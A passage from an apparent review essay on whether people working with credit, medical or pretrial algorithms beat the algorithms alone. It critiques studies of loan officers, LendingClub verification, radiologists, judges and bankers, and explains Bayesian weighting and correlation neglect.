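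For each loan, Chen and colleagues compare the actual profit with an estimate of what the company would have earned on the model's terms. In one example, the model recommended a credit line of 100,000 yuan at 15.8% interest, and the officer approved 200,000 yuan at 13.8%. The borrower drew 100,000 yuan, on which the company made 5,933 yuan. Chen and colleagues assume that with half the credit line, the borrower would have drawn half as much and repaid on the same schedule. On the model's terms, the company would then have made 3,491 yuan. They count the difference of 2,442 yuan, or 2.44% of the amount borrowed, as the officer's contribution.

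The officers' average contribution changed from about −0.5% in the December 2025 draft to +0.209% in the 2026 version. The median rose from 0.02% to 0.177%, and the share of loans with a positive contribution rose from 52% to 57%.

The two versions use different interest rates for loans the model would have denied. The earlier draft used the rate the model recommended in case the company made the loan anyway. The later version assumes the company would have lent the money to somebody else, and uses the average rate on loans approved in the previous month. This lowers the average interest rate on the model's side of the comparison from 18.15% to 16.39%, which probably explains most of the change from a loss to a gain. Either assumption is defensible, but if the choice between them determines whether officers come out ahead, the average is very weak evidence of who makes better decisions.

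Officers earn more than the model on average because they lend more. In the worked example, the officer made more profit even though her loan earned 5.9% of the amount borrowed, while the model's terms would have earned 7.0%. Across the sample, Chen and colleagues report that officers approved credit lines 27% larger than the model recommended, at lower interest rates and for eight months longer. Their average profit per loan was 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 yuan for the model, a gain of only 9%. Differences in the size of the credit line account for 37% of the variation in officers' contributions. Adding differences in interest rate and term, and whether the officer overrode a denial, raises this to only 42%.

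Lending more at a thinner margin is good business if the company has money to spare, but not if it could lend that money to borrowers who pay more. Either way, an officer can decide how much to lend without any special knowledge of the borrower.

### What helped and hurt the officers

Because the average is so uncertain, Chen and colleagues focused on what made an officer's contribution larger or smaller. They measured soft information from officers' written comments. They also looked for signs of fatigue, distrust of the model, and agency problems, which arise when the officer's interests differ from the company's.

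The table gives the difference in contribution associated with each factor, in yuan per 100,000 yuan borrowed. In July 2024 the company began to judge officers by the default rate of their loans, so the table shows the two halves of the year separately.

| Factor | Whole year | January to June | July to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long comments | +366 | +263 | +479 |
| Comments on business prospects | +215 | +22 | +466 |
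| Family support for the borrower | +460 | +204 | +787 |
| Explanation of a lawsuit or odd cash flow | +440 | +404 | +483 |
| Referral by a client or acquaintance | +219 | +267 | +154 |
| Officer and borrower from the same home town | −998 | −1,569 | −306 |
| Application handled by staff in a remote area | −596 | −884 | −203 |
| Officer behind colleagues in loans approved | −700 | −597 | −937 |
| Borrower has loans elsewhere | −1,465 | −1,324 | −1,718 |
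| Officer asked for data the model had already used | −481 | −353 | −737 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −233 | −1 | −603 |
| Working days around holidays | −385 | −221 | −846 |

All five measures of soft information are associated with better results. An example of soft information is one officer's note that a food processor's son was willing to share the interest payments. In the December draft, soft information mattered more when officers overrode the model's denial than when they agreed with the model, as one would expect if they used it to find good borrowers whom the model had rejected.

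Personal ties did more harm than the benefit from any kind of soft information. Officers contributed about 1,000 yuan less on loans to borrowers from their own home town, even though a shared home town could in principle help them learn about a borrower. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of favouritism.

Targets also made officers' decisions worse. The company displayed each officer's progress on a large screen, and those who were behind made less profitable decisions. In the December draft, loans approved in the last working hour on a Friday also did worse, by about 630 yuan per 100,000.

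Fatigue had a smaller effect. Officers contributed a little less around holidays and during the busiest hours, 10 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 5 p.m.

Officers did worst with borrowers who already had loans from other institutions, the largest effect in the table. The December draft attributed this to the complexity of such cases, whereas the 2026 version treats it as a sign of algorithm aversion, the tendency to give an algorithm less weight than it deserves. Officers may well have felt this aversion, since one told the researchers that "with more than ten years of experience, we have better judgement than the model." But a borrower's other debts are an indirect measure of an officer's attitude, and the numbers fit either explanation.

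A similar doubt applies to soft information. An officer who wants to lend far more than the model recommended has to justify it, and large loans may come with long comments for that reason alone. Since most of the measured contribution comes from loan size, comments could appear valuable even if they contained no information about the borrower.

The new pay policy gave the number of loans approved and their default rate equal weight in an officer's evaluation. After it began, the penalty for home-town ties shrank by four-fifths, and comments about family support became much more valuable. But officers who were behind their colleagues did worse than before, and fatigue began to matter. This is reasonable evidence that incentives affect whether people improve on a score, though there was no comparison group of officers whose pay stayed the same. The company also separated its lending and sales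 departments at about the same time, which might have caused some of these changes.

### The profits nobody observed

Liu, a discussant of the paper by Chen and colleagues, objected that the model's profits are imputed. Nobody knows what these borrowers would have done on the model's terms, so the estimate assumes that those who defaulted on an officer's loan would also have defaulted on the model's loan.

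Suppose the model recommends 50,000 yuan and the officer lends 100,000. The borrower can't manage the larger repayments, and the company loses 20,000 yuan. The borrower might have repaid the smaller loan in full, but the estimate assumes a proportional loss of 10,000 yuan, so the officer's mistake looks half as costly as it was. The problem is more serious for loans that the model would have denied, because the risk of default may be the reason for the denial. Liu remarks that under this assumption the model's recommendations contain no information about default risk, which is the main thing a credit model should provide.

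Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis without the loans that had defaulted, which the company defines as a payment more than 10 days late. Most of the results were similar, so the defaulted loans weren't responsible for the patterns in the table. But because this analysis leaves those loans out, it can't measure how much damage officers did by making them.

This company usually recovers at least the principal, because its staff visit borrowers who fall behind, contact their relatives and eventually sue, and because China doesn't allow personal bankruptcy. Liu's objection may therefore matter less for the profit figures. But Chen and colleagues say that too few borrowers failed to repay their principal for them to examine default, so the study can't test whether officers are good at predicting it.

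They ran three further checks. In the first, they used the model's own recommended interest rates for denied loans, as in the December draft. In the second, they assumed that borrowers would draw the same amount whatever their credit line, as long as the line allowed it. In the third, they predicted the officers' actual profit while holding the model's estimated profit fixed, which makes errors in the estimate less important.

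Only four of the twelve factors in the table had a detectable effect in the same direction in every check. Explanations of lawsuits or odd cash flows helped, while remote staff, being behind colleagues, and borrowers' other loans hurt. The home-town effect was large in the main analysis but disappeared in the last check. The evidence that officers benefit from soft information in general is therefore weaker than the main results suggest, although the explanations helped in every check.

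The data are also limited to loans that officers approved, because Chinese privacy law prevents the company from keeping rejected applicants' records. The company told the researchers that officers rarely reject an applicant whom the model has approved. If so, most of the missing cases are applicants whom both the officer and the model rejected, and leaving them out doesn't affect the average difference between officers and the model.

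Liu accepts this for the average but not for the results on soft information. If an officer overrides a denial only when she has heard something encouraging, the data will contain only the encouraging stories. The same selection could make agency problems look less harmful than they are. Liu suggests that the company count how often officers reject applicants whom the model approved. A share below 5% would be little cause for concern, but 20% to 30% would call for much more caution. A better comparison might also look at applicants whose underlying risk scores fell just above or just below the model's cut-off.

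### Verification at LendingClub

LendingClub, a large American peer-to-peer lender, used an algorithm to grade borrowers and set their interest rates. LendingClub also verified many borrowers' income or employment. *Second Opinions* (Woo, Kim and Ryu, 2026) treats this verification as a human review of the rate the algorithm set.

Woo and colleagues used loan data from 2007 to 2020 and grouped borrowers with identical recorded credit profiles. Within each group, borrowers whom LendingClub had verified paid significantly higher interest rates than the others. The researchers attribute these increases to human reviewers and find that they predicted default even after accounting for the algorithm's own rate.

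This is the regression test for residual information, using a change in the interest rate instead of an officer's opinion. The test works only if LendingClub chose borrowers for review at random and the researchers know what rate the algorithm set before the review, and there are problems with both assumptions.

*Second Opinions* states that LendingClub randomly selected a subset of borrowers for verification. The company did conduct some random checks, but its *When and Why We Verify Income and Income Source* lists random selection as the last of four reasons, after something in the applicant's credit profile or application, conflicting or unusual information, and suspected fraud. LendingClub verified 69.6% of the loans it issued from 2008 on, and the public data don't separate the random checks from the rest. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025), which uses LendingClub's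 loan records, lists only three verification statuses: not verified, source verified and verified.

Comparing borrowers with identical profiles helps only if the profiles include whatever led LendingClub to verify one borrower and not another. They probably don't, because LendingClub says it uses statistical models with hundreds of data points to pick out applications that need further confirmation.

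Suppose two applicants look the same in the public records, but LendingClub's model also uses unpublished data suggesting that one of them is riskier. The model gives that applicant a higher interest rate and flags the application for verification, and the applicant later defaults. A researcher who sees the higher rate, the verification and the default might conclude that a reviewer had spotted the risk, even though no person had contributed any information.

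The public records also don't include any rate the algorithm set before verification, only the interest rate on the loan. Researchers therefore have to infer what a verified borrower would have paid without the review, most naturally from similar borrowers who were not verified. Any difference then counts as a human adjustment, even if it came from the algorithm. Reviewers may not have changed interest rates at all. LendingClub's description mentions denying the loan or asking for more information when verification fails, but not charging more. Some of the checks were electronic, using income data from an outside provider, and may not have involved a reviewer's judgement.

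Woo and colleagues addressed one alternative explanation, that higher interest rates caused the defaults. They used a 2016 funding shock at LendingClub as an instrument, meaning an event that changed interest rates for reasons unrelated to any particular borrower's risk. They conclude that the higher rates mainly reflected existing risk. If the instrument is valid, this makes it less likely that the rates caused the defaults, but it doesn't show whether a person or the algorithm identified the risk.

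Even if reviewers did notice it, the explanation Woo and colleagues prefer is doubtful. They argue that people processed the same information differently from the algorithm, but verification exists to collect new information, such as payslips and tax forms. If an applicant claims to earn $90,000 and a payslip shows $60,000, the reviewer has learned a fact the algorithm did not have. LendingClub could enter the correct income into the algorithm and might get the same improvement without any human skill. Identical credit profiles can't rule this out, because they don't include what the reviewer found in the documents.

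In the study, borrowers whom LendingClub had verified paid more interest than similar unverified borrowers, and the extra interest was associated with more defaults. This is weak evidence that people improved on the algorithm. A much stronger test would use only the random checks and record each borrower's interest rate before and after the review.

### Evaluators who could see the model's reasons

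In *The Power of Disagreement*, Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) ran a field experiment in which human evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. Evaluators had either limited or rich information about applicants, and within each group only some could see the algorithm's reasons for its recommendation.

Evaluators and the algorithm together made better decisions than either did alone. This is the clearest example of complementarity in lending, though the size of the benefit varied across the four conditions.

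In an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, Lu says the algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually right. The improvement came from a fairly small number of cases in which evaluators corrected its mistakes, and frequent disagreement with it made decisions worse.

A loan officer can correct more of an algorithm's mistakes and still make worse decisions overall if she also overrides more of its correct decisions. Suppose the algorithm is right about 90 applicants in 100. If she overrides it six times and corrects four mistakes, she introduces two new ones, and 92 decisions are right. If she overrides it 20 times and corrects seven mistakes, she introduces 13 new ones, and only 84 decisions are right.

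Seeing the algorithm's reasons helped evaluators choose when to disagree with it, though they didn't disagree much more often. They were more likely to disagree when the reasons seemed to contradict each other, for example if the algorithm recommended denial although most of the facts it highlighted favoured the applicant. Those disagreements were more likely to improve the decision.

Evaluators and the algorithm also disagreed because of general differences in how they made decisions, but Wang and colleagues found that these differences did not improve the results. Adding a different point of view may therefore not be enough to help lenders.

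The evaluators improved on the existing algorithm, apparently by recognising when it was unreliable, partly from its own output. This differs from the soft information that people contributed in the other studies. But if contradictory reasons are a good sign of error, the lender could program a computer to look for them or use them to build a better model, so the experiment doesn't show that only a person could have made these corrections.

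Lu also reports that working together reduced the number of good applicants whom the lender wrongly rejected, without significantly increasing the number of bad loans. Wrong rejections are hard to count because of the selective-labels problem. W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* (2025), an account of field experiments that Lu and Zhang ran with a Chinese microlender, describes default rates as the measure of success, but default rates cover only loans that a lender made. The finding on wrong rejections is therefore only as reliable as the repayment records behind it, and it comes from a single experiment with an unusually accurate algorithm.

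None of these four studies varied how finely officers saw the score, which Dreyfuss and Hoong did in an experiment with loan specialists.

### The lending studies compared

*Humans + AI in Commercial Banking* (Su, 2025) describes a trial now under way that could provide better records. The trial is due to include 200 loan officers and 5,000 applications at a bank, and to finish in September 2027. Half of the officers work unassisted, and the rest use one of two versions of an AI assistant. The researchers will record the officer's assessment, the AI's assessment and the officer's final action, so they can compare assisted officers with both unassisted officers and the AI alone. The main outcomes are the approval rate and the performance of approved loans, so the trial will still lack repayment records for rejected applicants.

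The table summarises the six completed studies, starting with the two in which people and models worked separately.

| Study | What it compared | What it found | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu | Officers' loan sizes with those based on a model's predictions | At least 38% more profit with the model, but officers' soft information predicted loan outcomes | Officers never saw the model's predictions |
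| Jansen and colleagues | Human underwriters with an algorithm, on randomly assigned car loans | 10.2% more profit and 6.8% lower default with the algorithm | No test of people and the algorithm together |
| Costello and colleagues | Suppliers with a slider for adjusting credit lines and suppliers without one | Better payment and credit risk with the slider, with the gain in credit risk confined to very opaque private customers | No test of the model alone |
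| Chen and colleagues | Actual profit on officers' terms with estimated profit on the model's terms | Average difference of −0.5% in one draft and +0.2% in the next | Estimate assumes the same defaults on both sets of terms |
| Woo and colleagues | Verified and unverified borrowers with identical recorded profiles | Higher interest rates for verified borrowers, and the increase predicted default | Much of the verification was targeted, and the rate before review has to be inferred |
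| Wang and colleagues | Evaluators alone, an algorithm alone, and both together | Better decisions together than from either alone | Some gains may not require a person, and wrong rejections are hard to measure |

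## Outside lending, do people with a model beat the model?

Among the lending studies, only the field experiment by Wang and colleagues measured the person alone, the model alone and the assisted person. Other fields have many more experiments of this kind. A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues covered 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It found that assisted people did worse on average than the better of the person alone and the model alone. The table breaks down that result.

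| Comparisons | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks | +0.19 |
| Person better than model when alone | +0.46 |
| Model better than person when alone | −0.54 |

The overall loss is small but probably real, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. Results varied a great deal between experiments.

In a decision task, people choose from a fixed set of options, such as approving or denying a loan. In a creation task, they produce something open-ended, such as a document or an image. About 85% of the comparisons involved decisions. Only 34 involved creation, and chance could explain the gain in those, although it is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two kinds of task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creation tasks are easier to divide between a person and a model, since the person can supply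 the idea and leave the routine parts to the model. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the model each made a complete decision, and the person then made the final choice.

Whether people or the model did better alone mattered even more. On tasks where people were better, people with the model beat both by a fair margin, so they did not simply end up somewhere between their own performance and the model's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the model. Another possible explanation is that people outperform a model mainly on tasks where they notice things it misses, and so have more to add to it. Credit decisions are probably among the tasks where the model is better alone, judging by the two lending studies in which people and models worked separately.

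Experiments that showed people the model's confidence did not have detectably better results than those that didn't. This is only weak evidence on whether a finer score helps, because the experiments also differed in many other ways.

### What the reviews leave out

Because Vaccaro and colleagues needed results for all three arrangements, their review excludes any task that a person or a model can't do alone. Some participants were doctors, but others were crowdworkers or students, who usually know nothing about a case beyond what appears on the screen. They can't gather more information the way a loan officer can by phoning a borrower. Many of the experiments also measured only overall accuracy, which can hide a person's value as a safeguard against rare but very serious mistakes. Only three experiments gave people and the model separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show whether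 that works better.

The search for papers ended in mid-2023, so it missed most experiments with generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover these newer systems with a review that AI agents conduct and keep updated. By October 2026, the review included 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People working with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better.

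The second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because most of the papers did not report how well the AI did by itself. It falls to 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked their work on samples of just 30 papers at each stage. The review excludes simple predictive models, so it does not directly apply to credit scores. But the losses are no smaller than in the earlier review, which suggests that they did not come mainly from the weakness of older AI.

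### Radiologists who saw an exact score

Radiologists can take into account a patient's symptoms, which a model given only the X-ray cannot use. A cloudy patch on a chest X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is a likely cause if the patient has had a persistent cough, and cancer becomes more likely without one.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read X-rays from 324 past patients. They randomly varied whether the radiologist saw the patient's history, which included the doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and, separately, whether she saw a model's score, given as a probability for each condition. The radiologist then used a slider to state her own probability and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up.

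Most of the radiologists read X-rays from a different set of patients in each of the four arrangements. Another 33 read the same 60 patients' X-rays in all four, with at least two weeks between readings of the same one, and 35 read X-rays from 50 patients first without the score and then with it. These repeated readings show how the score changes a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and doctors order further tests mainly for patients who already look ill. To establish a correct answer for each case, Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five experienced chest radiologists at another hospital to assess every patient. They counted a case as positive if the average of the five radiologists' probabilities was above 50%. This avoids the selective-labels problem, but it defines "correct" as agreeing with specialists, who may all make the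 same mistake. The specialists also saw the patient's history, which puts the model at a disadvantage.

Even so, the model was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given a random positive case and a random negative case, the model scores the positive one higher 85% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that the best possible combination of the score and a radiologist's own view would raise this to 88%, so the radiologists did have information to add. Some of that information came from the patient's history, which reduced the average error in the radiologists' probabilities by 4%.

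Seeing the score did not reduce the radiologists' average error, although their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the model's. They also took about 4% longer over each patient.

Seeing the score had no effect on average because it helped radiologists in some cases and misled them in others. When the score strongly indicated that a condition was absent (below 20%), seeing it made radiologists more accurate. When the score was in the middle of the range, seeing it made both their probabilities and their decisions worse. For scores between 20% and 60%, radiologists gave higher probabilities with the score than without it, although Agarwal and colleagues calculate that an ideal user would have given lower ones. Seeing the score also improved the assessments of radiologists who had been unsure and worsened those of radiologists who had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

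Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists gave the score too little weight and treated it as independent of their own view, although both came from the same X-ray (an error called correlation neglect).

### Dividing the cases

If seeing a score can make a radiologist worse, a hospital might do better to give some patients to the model and others to a radiologist who doesn't see the score. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to divide patients being checked for cloudy patches on the lungs. They assumed a radiologist costs $10 per patient, and inferred from the radiologists' recommendations that a missed condition is about twice as bad as a false alarm.

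The best way to divide cases between radiologists and the model depends on the cost of a missed condition. If that cost is below $100, the model should decide almost every case. If it is very high, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, and in most of those they should not see the score. That would lead to fewer costly errors than having a radiologist read every X-ray, and would save $4.90 per patient. If radiologists could combine the score properly with their own view, the best policy would show it to them far more often.

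The proposal comes from a calculation, and nobody has tried it on new patients. Radiologists who know that the model has already dealt with the clear cases might read the remaining X-rays differently. Few patients had scores above 80%, so the experiment also provides little evidence on who should decide those cases. Still, the calculation makes good use of the randomised results. It raises the possibility that a hospital could benefit from both the model and the radiologist without giving either one the other's assessment. A simple comparison between assisted and unassisted radiologists would miss this possibility.

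The radiologists in the experiment had only brief training with this model, and people may use a score better after months of practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans while a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. Individual radiologists ranged from rejecting half of the flagged clots to rejecting almost none.

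More agreement doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it as carefully. Patient mortality did not change, but mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists read scans correctly.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Angelova and colleagues studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation about whether to release a defendant before trial and could override it. The New York judges whom Kleinberg and colleagues compared with a model received no such recommendation. Angelova and colleagues' data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

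Angelova and colleagues used differences between strict and lenient judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants, as in the New York study. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

Random overrides usually make decisions worse. Suppose that 20% of the defendants an algorithm would release would miss court or commit a crime if freed, compared with 40% of those it would detain. A judge overrides 20 recommendations at random, detaining ten people the algorithm would have released and releasing ten it would have detained. Detaining the first ten prevents two incidents, and releasing the other ten leads to four. The same number of people are in jail, but there are two more incidents. To improve on the algorithm,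 the judge has to pick out people whose risk is very different from what their scores suggest.

Angelova and colleagues offer some evidence that judges who beat the algorithm make more use of relevant information it lacks and are less prone to overreact to striking events. People hope for the first when they leave the final decision to a judge, but a judge could have plenty of information and still overreact.

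The finding suggests that courts should care about which judges may override an algorithm, as well as how often they do. But a court that wanted to reserve overrides for its best judges would need a long record for each judge, because in any large group a few will look good by luck.

Judges also have aims besides predicting what a defendant will do. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants shortly before an election. The judges returned to their usual behaviour soon afterwards, and rates of misconduct hardly changed. Judges know as much about defendants just before an election as they do at other times, so at least some of their overrides at other times must have reflected something other than information.

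### A pretrial tool in Dane County

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* includes results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges seem to make better decisions than the county's risk tool. At a first hearing, the judge either requires cash bail or releases the defendant on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. The tool uses the defendant's age and criminal history to score the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, each on a six-level scale. It also gives a yes-or-no warning about violent crime. A fixed formula turns these into a recommendation for cash bail or a signature bond.

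The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output. In an interim analysis of 1,891 cases, about 40% of those in the trial, its effect on the judge's decisions was small:

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommended cash bail | 36.5% | 35.3% |
| Judge required cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge departed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

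With the tool, the judge agreed with its recommendations more often but required cash bail about as often as before. In most disagreements, the judge was more lenient than the tool recommended.

Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as a mistake if the judge required cash bail from a defendant who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to one who would not have. They looked separately at missing court, new crimes and new violent crimes. Seeing the tool made no detectable difference to the judge's error rate on any of the three. They therefore found no evidence of complementarity, which would require the judge with the tool to do better than the judge alone.

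This design gives only a range of possible results for the tool alone, but the range was enough to show that following the tool would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the judge's own decisions did. For violent crime, the tool's overall error rate would also have been higher than the judge's.

Much of the judge's apparent advantage over the tool may come from where the county set the tool's cut-off. Only 5% of the cases involved a new violent crime. If 5% is also the share of defendants who would commit one on a signature bond, then anyone who requires cash bail in 36% of cases must be wrong in at least 31% of all cases, even after finding every dangerous defendant. Someone who requires it in 25% of cases could be wrong in as few as 20%. The judge therefore had an advantage just by being more lenient. Finding out whether the judge knew more would require comparing the judge with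 a version of the tool that recommended cash bail as often as the judge required it.

The result also depends on how bad each mistake is. For missing court, the judge is clearly preferable to the tool only if an unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. For violent crime, the judge is preferable even if unnecessary bail is only about a third as bad as the crime. The tool was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers considered, from one-hundredth to 100 times.

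They also looked at when judges should see the tool's output, and found that it would help only for defendants with high scores and a warning about violence. Showing it only in those cases would lower the error rate for new crimes by about one percentage point. As in the radiology experiment, the benefit of seeing a score depended on the score itself, but here the estimated gain is too small to matter much in practice.

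### Bankers who could change the advice

In a savings-bank experiment in Germany, bankers advised savers on whether to invest in loans. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, trained a model on more than a million past loans from a peer-to-peer lending platform. The model used seven facts about each loan, such as the amount, the interest rate and the borrower's income, and was right about 73% of the loans used to test it.

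The researchers then asked 27 bankers to assess ten loans each, drawn from a set of 24. The bankers first recommended whether to invest, then saw the model's estimate of the risk and made a final recommendation. The estimate appeared as one of seven bands, from "extremely low" (below 10%) to "extremely high" (90% or more), and the bankers did not see whether the model recommended investing. For each banker, the researchers picked one initial and one final recommendation at random and paid ten euros for each that was correct.

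The bankers' final recommendations agreed with the model's 70% of the time. They were three percentage points less accurate than the model's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that giving a banker the final say did not make the advice worse.

That is a reasonable description of the result, but it doesn't show that the bankers added anything. They departed from the model in 30% of cases, and each departure either corrected a mistake or introduced one. Since the net loss was three points, slightly under half of the departures would have been corrections.

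They had little chance to do better, because they saw the same seven facts as the model and couldn't speak to the borrower. They could have improved on it only by interpreting those facts better. The experiment is also too small to rule out a modest gain or a larger loss. Yang and colleagues caution that the comparison depends on the 24 loans they chose, which were balanced between those that defaulted and those that did not.

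The bankers did make customers more likely to take the advice. In the second part of the study, 130 customers decided whether to invest in ten of the loans, before and after receiving advice. Some learned that the advice came from an AI, and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. For four of the loans, where both groups received identical advice, customers followed it 79% of the time when they thought a banker had been involved and 68% of the time when they thought it came from the AI alone.

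A third group, who were not told about the AI, followed the banker's advice about as often as those who knew that the banker had used one. So customers do not seem to have believed that a banker and an AI together gave more accurate advice. A further online experiment suggested that they found it emotionally easier to trust a person. Because the advice was right for seven of the ten loans, following it more often left customers better off. A person can therefore help a bank's customers without adding any information about the loans, although the same trust would also make bad advice more persuasive.

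### A cancer trial with no model-alone group

Yang and colleagues could compare their bankers with the model because the outcome of every loan was already known. Researchers who test AI on patients in real time often have only two groups, one with AI assistance and one without.

The largest recent example is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In AI-supported screening, the AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read each mammogram, then helped them look for signs of cancer.

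AI-supported screening found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women who did not have cancer. With AI, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women came to light between screenings, compared with 1.76 under standard screening. Chance could explain that difference, but the trial did show that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse, which was all it was designed to show. An earlier analysis of the same trial found that AI also saved work by reducing the number of readings by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

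This is excellent evidence for a health service choosing between these two kinds of screening, but it does not show whether the radiologists improved on the AI. The published comparison would look the same whether they did or not. If the AI alone, set to raise the same number of false alarms, would have found 78% of cancers, the radiologists raised detection by 2.5 percentage points. If it would have found 83%, they lowered detection by 2.5 points by dismissing some cancers that the AI had correctly identified.

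We also can't tell from the trial whether radiologists found more cancers because the AI marked suspicious areas or because it flagged which mammograms needed a second reader. Only the first involves a radiologist combining the AI's assessment of a mammogram with her own.

A third group of women, screened by AI alone, would settle the question, but doctors might reasonably refuse to run such a trial. The researchers could instead use existing records to look up the AI's assessment of every woman who turned out to have cancer, and count how many of those cancers the AI had flagged and the radiologists had dismissed. Counting the AI's false alarms would be harder, because a woman whom the AI flagged and the radiologists cleared would usually have had no further tests. Even if she stayed well for two years, she might have had a slow-growing cancer that the AI had correctly flagged.

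## Why do people lose information when they combine a score with their own view?

An officer who ignored the score would do as well as she does alone, and one who always copied it would do as well as the model. People who combine the score with their own judgment often do worse than the model, and sometimes worse than they would have done without it, as the radiologists did when scores were in the middle of the range.

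People lose information in four main ways. They may give the score too little weight (under-response) or too much (over-response). They may count the same evidence twice because they treat the score as independent of their own view (correlation neglect). They may also look less carefully once they have a score, which leaves them with less information of their own to add.

### Weighing the score

The correct way to combine the two sources is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in odds. Odds of 3 to 1 mean that three applicants repay for each one who defaults, a 75% chance. If H is the officer's own view and A is the score, then

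odds of repayment given H and A = odds given H × P(A | repays, H) / P(A | defaults, H).

The fraction is a likelihood ratio. Among applicants the officer views the same way, it measures how much more common this score is for those who repay than for those who default. Limiting the comparison to these applicants leaves out any evidence she has already counted.

Agarwal and colleagues describe departures from this rule with a formula that follows work by the economist David Grether in 1980:

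log(officer's final odds) = d × log(odds given H) + b × log(likelihood ratio of A).

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b and d both equal to 1. Suppose the officer thinks repayment and default are equally likely, and the score has a likelihood ratio of 4. The correct odds are 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If she under-responds, with b at 0.5, she reaches only 2 to 1, or 67%. If she over-responds, with b at 1.5, she reaches 8 to 1, or 89%.

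Under-response wastes information, but on its own it can't make an officer's decisions worse than they would be without the score. Suppose her own odds are 2 to 1 in favour of repayment and the score has a likelihood ratio of one quarter. The correct odds are 1 to 2, so she should deny the loan. If b is one quarter, she gets odds of about 1.4 to 1 and approves it, but she would have made the same mistake without the score. Agarwal and colleagues prove more generally that if an officer weighs her own view correctly and only under-responds to the score, then whenever the score changes her decision, the change is right.

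Over-response has no such limit. If her own odds are 4 to 1 and the score has a likelihood ratio of one third, the correct odds are 4 to 3 and she should approve. With b at 2, she calculates odds of 4 to 9 and denies a loan she would have approved without the score.

The same group of people can reject too much correct advice and accept too much wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, which means they rejected more than a quarter of the correct advice and accepted about three-fifths of the wrong advice. They were right in about 64% of trials, but would have been right in 75% if they had always followed the advice. More detailed displays led people to follow the advice more often but did not help them tell correct advice from wrong advice.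 Telling people to trust a model more can therefore lead them to accept more wrong advice as well as more correct advice.

### Counting one fact twice

Suppose 600 people apply for loans, of whom 100 will repay and 500 will default, so the prior odds of repayment are 1 to 5. Some applicants have a supply contract with a large retailer. The contract is three times as common among those who repay (60 out of 100) as among those who default (100 out of 500), so its likelihood ratio is 3. The correct odds of repayment for applicants with a contract are 60 to 100, or 3 to 5, so a lender that approves only when repayment is more likely than not should deny these applicants.

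The officer reads the contract and correctly gets odds of 3 to 5. The model's data includes the contract, and its score also corresponds to 3 to 5. If she treats the score as separate evidence, she multiplies by 3 again, gets 9 to 5, and approves.

Odds of 9 to 5 would be right if the officer's and the model's estimates were based on two different facts that were independent and equally informative. Both facts would then be true of 36 of the 100 people who repay and 20 of the 500 who default. But here both estimates are based on the same fact, so counting it again doesn't narrow the group of 160 applicants. The officer and the model are each perfectly calibrated, but her combined estimate is wrong because she treats their agreement as new evidence.

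Under-responding to the score can cancel this error. If the officer counts the contract fully in her own view but gives the score only a quarter of the weight she thinks it deserves, she gets odds of about 4 to 5 and correctly denies the loan. In this example, any fraction below about 0.46 of that weight leads to the right decision. Persuading her to trust the score fully, without telling her where it came from, would make her decisions worse.

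### How overlap changes who should decide

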